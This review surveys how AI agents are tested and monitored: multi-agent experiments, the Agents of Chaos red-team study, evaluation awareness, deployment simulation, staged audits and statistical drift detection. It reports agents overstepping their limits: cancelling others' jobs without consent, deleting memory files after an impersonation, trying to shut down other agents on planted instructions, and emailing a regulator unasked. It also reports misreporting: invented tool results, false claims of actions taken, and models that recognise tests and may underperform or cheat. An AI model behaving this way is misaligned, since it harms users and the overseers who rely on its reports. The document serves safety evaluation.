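Agents in larger teams often did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while those built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a tester who looked only at the total score would favour agents that interfere with other people's jobs.

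The coordinator sees every request and makes every decision, so it differs from a team in several ways. The comparison therefore shows that the arrangement matters, but not which part of it matters. Paliskara and colleagues changed one part at a time to find out.

In another environment, agents edited a shared food order or travel booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated failed runs, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% of failed runs repeated without the block.

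More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook anyone they displaced. With Opus 5, agents that couldn't message each other succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for those that could. Both groups could read shared notes about patients. The messaging team's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when it received clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. This was higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator didn't receive the new instructions and might have improved with them too.

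Shared budgets, calendars and orders are common at work, so these scenarios are more realistic than an impossible programming problem. However, every scenario is designed to contain a conflict. Testing groups of agents also takes a lot of compute. An Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens in a single run through the 74 scenarios that the researchers plan to release.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

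In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner couldn't use Ash's email until he reinstalled it, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

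In another case, which resembles a paired test, a researcher tried the same trick in two channels. They first changed their Discord name to match the owner's and gave Ash orders in a channel where the two had already talked. Ash checked the account number, which hadn't changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. There, Ash accepted the orders and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions.

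Some failures passed between agents. Ash agreed to follow a set of rules in an online document that a researcher could edit. The researcher later added a "holiday" on which Ash should try to make other agents shut down. Ash emailed another agent to try to get it to shut down, and shared the document with a third agent without being told to. Contact between agents could also help. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, and the two agreed to be more careful.

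The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. It doesn't estimate how often they happen. Some details are also uncertain. The paper reports that two agents, asked to keep replying to each other, did so for at least nine days, but on the study's website, also called *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira (2026) says the exchange lasted about an hour.

This appears to be the paper that Patil cites in VentureBeat as a reason for testing agents together. Patil doesn't name it, but the date, the number of researchers and the universities match. According to Patil, it found that well-aligned agents drift towards manipulation and false reports of success "purely from incentive structures, no adversarial prompting required".

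The paper documents false reports of success, such as Ash's claim about the email, but it doesn't support the rest of the description. The researchers set out to manipulate the agents, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and none of the 16 case studies compares agents under different incentives. When Ash tried to shut down other agents, it was following instructions that a person had planted. In *AI agents aren’t going rogue, they’re just bad at following instructions*, Boran (2026) found the same claim about incentives circulating on social media and objected that the paper mainly shows agents with a poor grasp of authority and consequences.

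Vaid's experiments, published months after *Agents of Chaos*, come closer to what Patil describes. Nobody urged those agents to cheat, but a sentence about how the automatic check worked led many of them to cheat. That experiment concerned faulty programming tests rather than manipulation, however, and it used only gpt-5.6-luna.

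## Tests that imitate real use

The experiments described so far changed an agent's conditions on purpose. Every test also differs from real use in a way testers rarely intend, because the work isn't real. The customer is fictional, the database contains invented names, and deleting it harms nobody. Moving from testing to deployment is therefore itself a distribution shift, and a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model says so.

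*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluation awareness can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Testers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that behaviour in real use is always a little worse than in tests.

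### How easily models recognise a test

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the model's runs on traditional tests of mathematics, programming, deception and reward hacking, along with its real ChatGPT conversations, and judged whether each came from a test. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as tests, but it gave only 5.38% of the real conversations that label.

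The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. So the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

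| What the researchers measured | Real conversations | Tests for deception and reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels the run a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

The middle row probably underestimates awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a similar comparison for another developer's model, cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance using the internal activations of each of six models.

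Li and colleagues compared 12 models on 746 transcripts of tests and real use. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good response would look like. They calculated the probability that each model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. The real transcripts came from public collections, so a model might do better or worse on a particular company's traffic.

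### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments that alter that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who inserted or removed test-aware statements in a model's reasoning and found that this changed how often it took covert actions. Other work it cites found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, but this correlation could have other causes.

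Some evidence suggests otherwise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the others.

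A 99% detection rate therefore casts doubt on a test result without proving it wrong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can make a test look like real use by building it from real use. Williams and colleagues do this with a five-step method they call deployment simulation.

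1. They randomly sample points in recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including a user's message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and record how often it appears. If it appears in 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, they forecast a rate of 20 per 100,000 after release.
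5. After release, they apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The method largely removes the need to imagine what users will ask. It also samples situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so the results don't need reweighting unless those proportions change.

The main experiments used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding agent, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's use.

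On all three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real ones. But the model was continuing conversations it had written itself, whereas before a release, the new model has to continue conversations written by an older one. Li and colleagues found that how real a transcript looked to every judge depended on which model had written it, and that regenerating up to nine of the final messages didn't remove the effect. They compared models from different companies, so the difference between successive GPT-5 models may be smaller.

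### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with results from Challenging Prompts, an existing set of OpenAI tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They could compare the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

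Three of the baseline's six errors concerned extremist content. Challenging Prompts had found no failures of that kind in any of the models, so it predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, simulation would have scored nine out of ten and the baseline seven. Across all 27 changes, including the 14 smaller ones, simulation scored 20 and the baseline 16. Simulation still did better, but the gap between 92% and 54% overstates the advantage it would have on most releases. Developers also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so they can't tell which forecasts deserve the most trust.

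Predicting the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared their forecasts with the assumption that each rate would match GPT-5.2's. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but showed no overall gain (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is already a good forecast, and a simulation can easily add error.

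The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
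| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but acts as though it had searched for information. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. It also predicted a decrease when the problem was tripling, so a developer who trusted it would have believed that the problem was nearly solved.

The audit step did better with the same behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later showed that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer problems.

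The researchers made their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the second set, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results, but they don't fully test what the company could have predicted before the release.

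### Changed conversations and an imperfect environment

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the software around it. The researchers separated these errors by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let r(5.4→5.2) be its misbehaviour rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation, r(5.4→5.4) its rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

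r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right compares two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, so it measures the effect of changed use. The second compares the simulated environment with the real one for the same kind of conversations. If using older conversations doubled the rate and the simulation halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by accident. The researchers found that the two errors sometimes partly cancelled.

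The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used in production, which they have since corrected. That is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But these were successive versions of one product, and a larger change in what the product can do could change how people use it much more.

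Because outside researchers rarely have access to recent private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, so even conversations more than a year old contained some useful information.

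### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original run. Letting an untested agent use the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this problem with about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's own employees. They had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of work that GPT-5.4 had originally done, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator wrote a reply, using four kinds of help:

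- the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same call and reproduce temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and replies
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated versions of a turn in random order and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

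The simulated replies may have been wrong despite the near parity. An invented database record can look normal and still lead the agent to a different decision. The simulator and the judge were also copies of the same model, and Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, warns that simulators and graders can share blind spots. A more direct check was to have GPT-5.4 redo its own runs with simulated tools. Its misbehaviour rates were similar to those in real internal use, which suggests that the simulated tools didn't greatly distort its behaviour.

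### When an agent leaves the recorded path

A simpler replay gives the agent the recorded tool replies in their original order. Song says this can fail even when nothing important has changed. Suppose the old agent read a customer's submission and then the company's policy, and a new version reads them in the opposite order. A fixed replay would return the submission when the new version requested the policy. Song's remedy is to match each reply to the content of the call, so the order doesn't matter.

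Matching can't supply a reply that nobody recorded. In Patil's scenario, the old agent saw a high anomaly score and rolled back the software. A better agent might check the job schedule, but the log contains no reply to that query. If a simulator invents the answer "no jobs running", the better agent may also roll back and fail the test. If the agent waits instead, the rest of the log is useless, because the later readings were taken during an outage that the new agent did not cause. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a way to handle such a change, in which the tester discards every later result that depends on the changed step, keeps the rest, and records what follows as a separate branch.

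On long tasks, a new agent is very likely to depart from the log. Suppose it has a 95% chance of making the recorded choice at each step, independently of the other steps. It would follow the recorded path for 50 steps in only about 8% of runs (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). If the tester scores only those runs, selection bias will make the new agent look much like the old one, because the test excludes every run in which the new agent acted differently, whether the difference was an improvement or a new mistake.

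Deployment simulation limits this problem by regenerating only one turn, but the older model's behaviour still shaped the conversation up to that point. Users also adapt to what a model can do. People who know that an agent can't book flights will stop asking it to, so the logs will contain few flight requests for testing a successor that can.

The same gap appears when developers add a tool. Old conversations contain no replies from a new payment service and few occasions to use it, so replaying more of them won't show whether the agent would pay the wrong person. For this reason, Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about large changes in what a model can do.

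Simulations are also likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below one in ten million. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. That could help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not with failures that only a new tool makes possible.

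### More realistic staged audits

Testers can stage a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one to appear in the logs. Many developers do this with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. The tester gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to check whether the agent will sabotage a competitor. The auditor then plays the user and writes the tool replies for up to 30 turns. These audits can cover situations that replay can't, but the models under test usually recognise them as staged.

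Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways to make tests more realistic. In critique refinement, a copy of the model under test criticises each of the auditor's proposed messages and suggests how to make it more like real use. The auditor rewrites the message, and the copy chooses the more convincing version. In the main setting, four drafts are refined twice each and then compared in a knockout contest. The second method, called DISH, runs the model inside the scaffold it would use in deployment, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions are genuine.

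To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the model an audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the copy chose the audit, so 50% would again mean that it chose audits and real transcripts equally often. The arrows show the change from an ordinary Petri audit.

| Model under test | All kinds of audit, with critique refinement | Coding audits, with DISH |
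|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Claude Opus 4.7's win rate rose from 1% to 2% in the coding audits. Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Using both remedies gave every model its highest win rate in the coding audits, including 9% for GPT-5.5, but all the models could still usually recognise the audit.

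An audit can have a low win rate because of its subject as well as its execution. An attempt to sabotage a competitor looks unusual beside an ordinary chat, however well the auditor writes it. To separate these causes, the researchers started audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the same task, neither remedy alone raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so the environments themselves were still unconvincing.

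The more realistic audits also found different misbehaviour. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour involved drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and could not reach anyone. Those conditions never occurred together in the realistic audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. Its overall score for worrying behaviour was also lower in the realistic audits.

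The scores of the other three models rose. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a harmful purpose was stated openly in an ordinary audit, but often went along with the same kind of harm when it was part of routine work, even after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken, skipped required approvals, or gave in when a sympathetic user disagreed with it. Ordinary audits alone would have led an owner to prepare for the wrong failures.

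Something other than evaluation awareness may explain these changes. The refined audits were less blunt, more gradual and longer, so the models faced different situations as well as more believable ones. Critique refinement also made the auditor stray from its instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, where its score for following them fell from 0.88 to 0.73. But GPT-5.5's bad behaviour also fell in audits that stayed on topic, so straying is unlikely to explain the fall. To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers would have to keep the events of an audit the same and change only the clues that it is a test.

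Making tests realistic also takes compute that testers could use to search harder for bad behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns, spread over several versions of each scenario, using about as much compute as critique refinement. The worst version contained more worrying behaviour than the refined audit but was much less realistic. A tester who wants to know what a model might do under any circumstances would prefer the longer search. Critique refinement is better suited to showing what the model would do when it believes the work is real.

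### From replay to live release

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) arranges tests of agents that run computer services in steps of increasing realism and risk. A result supports claims only up to the step at which the tester obtained it.

| Test | What the agent does | What the test can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Diagnoses past or invented faults | Whether it finds known causes | Whether it would gather the right evidence itself |
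| Replay | Works through records of real use | How it handles a realistic mix of past cases | What happens after it leaves the recorded path |
| Sandbox | Uses tools in an isolated copy | Whether it can act and recover from mistakes | Whether the staged faults resemble real ones |
| Shadow running | Watches live events without changing anything | What it would propose in current conditions | What its proposals would have caused |
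| Limited live release | Takes narrow, reversible actions on a small part of the service | Whether results improve, and what harm it does | Rare failures and actions outside its limits |

Deployment simulation is on the replay step, though simulated tools bring it closer to a sandbox. Petri audits are sandbox tests. The lower steps are still useful to testers who can run the higher ones, because a past incident has a known cause and they can check the agent's reasoning against it. On one set of 500 fault records that Zhao and colleagues describe, the right service was named in 76.0% of cases, but the complete set of root causes was named in only 20.7%. A live trial that recorded only whether the service recovered could miss that difference.

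Zhao and colleagues reviewed 22 systems that use language models to run services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and only two could act by themselves within set limits. The evidence for one of these was a study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and for the other, a set of interactive benchmarks. Neither had a controlled comparison in live use.

Shadow running might have caught the fault in Patil's rollback agent without causing an outage. On the night of the batch job, the agent would have proposed a rollback, the software would have blocked it, and an engineer could have seen the next morning that the cluster had been healthy. A limited release on one small cluster would have caused a smaller outage. Either trial would have had to include a night when the job ran. If the job runs once a quarter, a two-week trial has about a 15% chance of including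 it, so the owner would need to schedule the trial to include the job or keep monitoring the agent after release.

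## Statistical detection of shift in running agents

After release, an agent's owner can compare its current work with that from a period when it was working well, and investigate if the two differ by more than chance would explain. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as detecting a change in a stream of data quickly while limiting false alarms. A detector can monitor the agent's inputs, behaviour or outcomes.

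| What the detector watches | Data it needs | How soon it can warn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Requests and tool replies, or summaries of them | Before the agent acts | Ordinary-looking inputs that now call for a different action |
| Behaviour | Tool calls, escalations and run lengths, with a healthy period for comparison | During a run, or after a few hundred runs | Harmful work that follows the usual pattern |
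| Outcomes | A reliable label for whether each run succeeded | After enough labels arrive, which may take months | Rare failures, until many have occurred |

### Inputs

Privacy rules often prevent a company from reading its customers' requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft monitors an agentic product that serves hundreds of millions of users. Software inside the protected system describes each request on 21 dimensions, such as its purpose, tone and length, and only these descriptions leave the system. The researchers then score how closely a test set matches live use, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than random shuffling.

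An old, hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of traffic from April 2026, while a synthetic set built to resemble that traffic scored 0.917. When another model graded the agent's work, average accuracy was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. The old set probably made the agent look better than it was. However, a language model wrote the synthetic requests, and artificial wording may explain part of the difference.

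### Behaviour

*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent calls each tool, the order of its calls and the values it passes to them. Such measures need no labels. Suppose an agent has escalated 4% of its runs over a long period, but escalates only 10 of the latest 500. The expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4, so

z = (10 − 20) / 4.4 ≈ −2.3.

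If nothing had changed, a count this low would occur about 1% of the time. This assumes the owner knows the 4% escalation rate precisely. If the owner had estimated it from 20 escalations in only 500 earlier runs, z would be about −1.9.

The test doesn't explain the fall. Requests may have become easier, the agent may have improved, or it may have stopped recognising doubtful cases. Someone has to read some of the runs to find out.

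The way an agent makes decisions can also change while its behaviour stays steady. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before. A monitor that tracks only the approval rate would not detect this change.

### Outcomes

Labelled outcomes show directly whether the agent is doing worse, but rare failures require many labels. Suppose the failure rate doubles from p₀ = 0.1% to p₁ = 0.2%. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of labelled runs needed is about

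n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 8,000.

In 8,000 runs, the owner would expect 8 failures at the old rate of 0.1% and 16 at the new rate of 0.2%. A team that checks 50 runs a day would need 160 days to check that many. If the agent does 1,000 runs a day, it would cause about 160 extra failures in that time. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would take only about 150 labelled runs.

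### Comparing old runs with new ones

A two-sample test can compare whole distributions, rather than the single rates compared above. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, k, which measures the similarity of two items:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

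If the old and new items come from the same distribution, the terms cancel out apart from chance variation.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an agent's choice of tool, with a kernel that equals 1 when two choices match and 0 when they don't. Suppose an agent that handles server alerts used to begin by reading the logs 60% of the time, checking the job schedule 30% and rolling back 10%. It still begins with the logs 60% of the time, but now begins by checking the schedule 10% of the time and rolling back 30%. Two old choices match with probability 0.46, as do two new ones, while an old and a new choice match with probability 0.42. MMD² is therefore 0.46 + 0.46 − 0.84 = 0.08.

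To test whether chance could explain an MMD² of 0.08, the tester mixes the old and new runs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates MMD² for each split. If 1% of the splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is about 0.01. The tester should keep each run whole when splitting, because the choices within a run depend on one another.

*AgentProv* counts two choices as a match only if the agent made them in response to the same prompt template. Changes in customer requests therefore can't explain a difference, so the owner can look for the cause in the model or the software around it.

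Testers can also train a classifier on half of the data to tell old runs from new ones, then test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. If it is right on 116 of 200 runs, 16 more than expected, z is 16/√50 ≈ 2.3. The owner can then often find what changed by reading the runs that the classifier most confidently labelled as new.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many of these methods on images, using simulated shifts such as added noise, rotation and missing classes. The best method used an existing image classifier and tested whether each of its outputs had changed, correcting for multiple tests. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% and 67%. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of shifts that affected every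 image, but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of them. An agent's owner who collects a hundred runs after an update could easily miss a problem that affects only one kind of request.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

An ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at the data. Repeating it after every new run adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard z-test at the 5% level on streams in which nothing changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

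CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that adds up small deviations over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ).

Here zₜ is how far the latest measurement is above normal, in standard deviations, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. In normal conditions, the allowance pulls S back towards zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. If every measurement rises to 0.8, S grows by 0.3 each time and passes the threshold after 14 measurements, although a single reading of 0.8 would be unremarkable. A single reading of 5 would trigger the alarm immediately.

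A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but later warnings. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which a threshold of ln γ keeps the average time to a false alarm at γ steps or more. The threshold is 6.9 for 1,000 steps and 9.2 for 10,000, so making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay before a warning by only about a third.

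*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that every detector has a minimum delay for a given rate of false alarms, and that CUSUM approaches this minimum as false alarms become very rare. Practical detectors can be much slower. In the paper's task of detecting when a model starts inventing things, the minimum was about 1.3 tokens, but a trained CUSUM detector took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught.

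Li instead uses an e-process, which resembles a series of bets that something has changed. In the escalation example, the owner could start with a stake of 1 and bet that the rate has fallen from 4% to 2%. Each escalation multiplies the stake by 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, and each run without one multiplies it by 0.98/0.96 ≈ 1.021. If the rate is still 4%, the expected gain is zero, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the owner checks.

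After 10 escalations in 500 runs, the stake would be about 24, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The single z-test gave a probability of about 1% for such a low count. The betting result is weaker because the test allows the owner to check after every run. The owner must also choose the 2% rate before seeing the data, and a poor choice would make the stake grow more slowly.

The same method can work within a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a system by Sadhuka and colleagues in which a second model scores the run after each step. The stake grows when the scores look more like those of past failures than of past successes.

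### What monitors catch in agent runs

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on 2,823 agent runs. The monitor learned from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool called and the time taken. It added up the prediction errors separately for each kind of data and raised an alarm if any total grew too large. Scoring a step took about 200 microseconds, far less than asking another model to judge it.

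Across nine sets of runs with deliberately caused failures, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of the runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which it received the wrong document. A wrong number in the right format changes nothing that the monitor measures, so detecting it requires checking the number against an outside source.

The monitor also had to learn each agent's normal behaviour separately. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones only about as well as chance (a score of 0.527, where chance is 0.5). After recalibration on the Llama model, the score was 0.885. An owner who changes models therefore has to collect new healthy runs, and has no reliable monitor while doing so, even though new problems are quite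 likely during that time.

Many agents also fail too quickly for a method that accumulates evidence to catch them. In a collection of runs from another project, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. When its threshold was set to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would.

Simple checks did better than the monitor where the task had a known procedure. Dubey wrote software that recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. The software caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after studying those failures, but on 120 later runs they still caught 93%, again with no false alarms. Such checks are harder to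 write for open-ended work, where nobody can list the required calls in advance.

Published results can also make detectors look more useful than they would be in deployment. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed detectors whose main test sets contained 39% to 50% attacks or anomalies. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half of all runs are bad, but fewer than 2% are correct if one run in 1,000 is bad. In the second case, staff will probably start ignoring the alarms.

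### Fewer labels, and judges that change

An owner can reduce the cost of labelling by having another model label most runs and having people check a few. Suppose the model labels 3% of all runs as failures. If people find failures in 4% of a sample where the model also labelled 3% as failures, the corrected estimate is 4%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with a sequential test. The test raises an alarm only on strong evidence that the average loss has risen by more than a chosen amount, so unusual inputs alone don't trigger it.

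The test used a small model that answered questions, with one correctly labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. At step 200, the questions became harder, and the model's true average loss passed the limit at about step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the correct labels. The earliest alarm came at about step 450, with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, which was still about 170 steps after the loss passed the limit.

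The method averages the loss since monitoring began, which can hide a recent problem in a long-running agent. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of its first 100,000 runs, then in 0.2% of later runs, and the limit is 0.15%. The average won't reach the limit until the agent has done another 100,000 runs. An owner could avoid this by restarting the average at regular intervals.

A language model used as a judge can also change without notice, so Li has the current judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. A decline in the product can't affect those old answers, so a change in their marks suggests that the judge has changed.

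In the main test, Li replaced the judge with a newer version that gave higher marks. With 200 fixed answers, and one re-marked for every five new items, the system detected the change in all 60 trials on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically about 500 items later. With 50 fixed answers, re-marked a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7% of trials. A stricter judge is a harder problem because its lower marks look like a decline in the product. In 120 trials with a stricter judge on chatbot answers, some of which also included a real decline in quality, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110.

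### Scoring a single unfamiliar input

The tests described so far need many inputs or steps, but an agent may have to decide whether to trust a single input. An out-of-distribution score estimates how unusual that input is, and the software can stop or escalate if the score passes a threshold.

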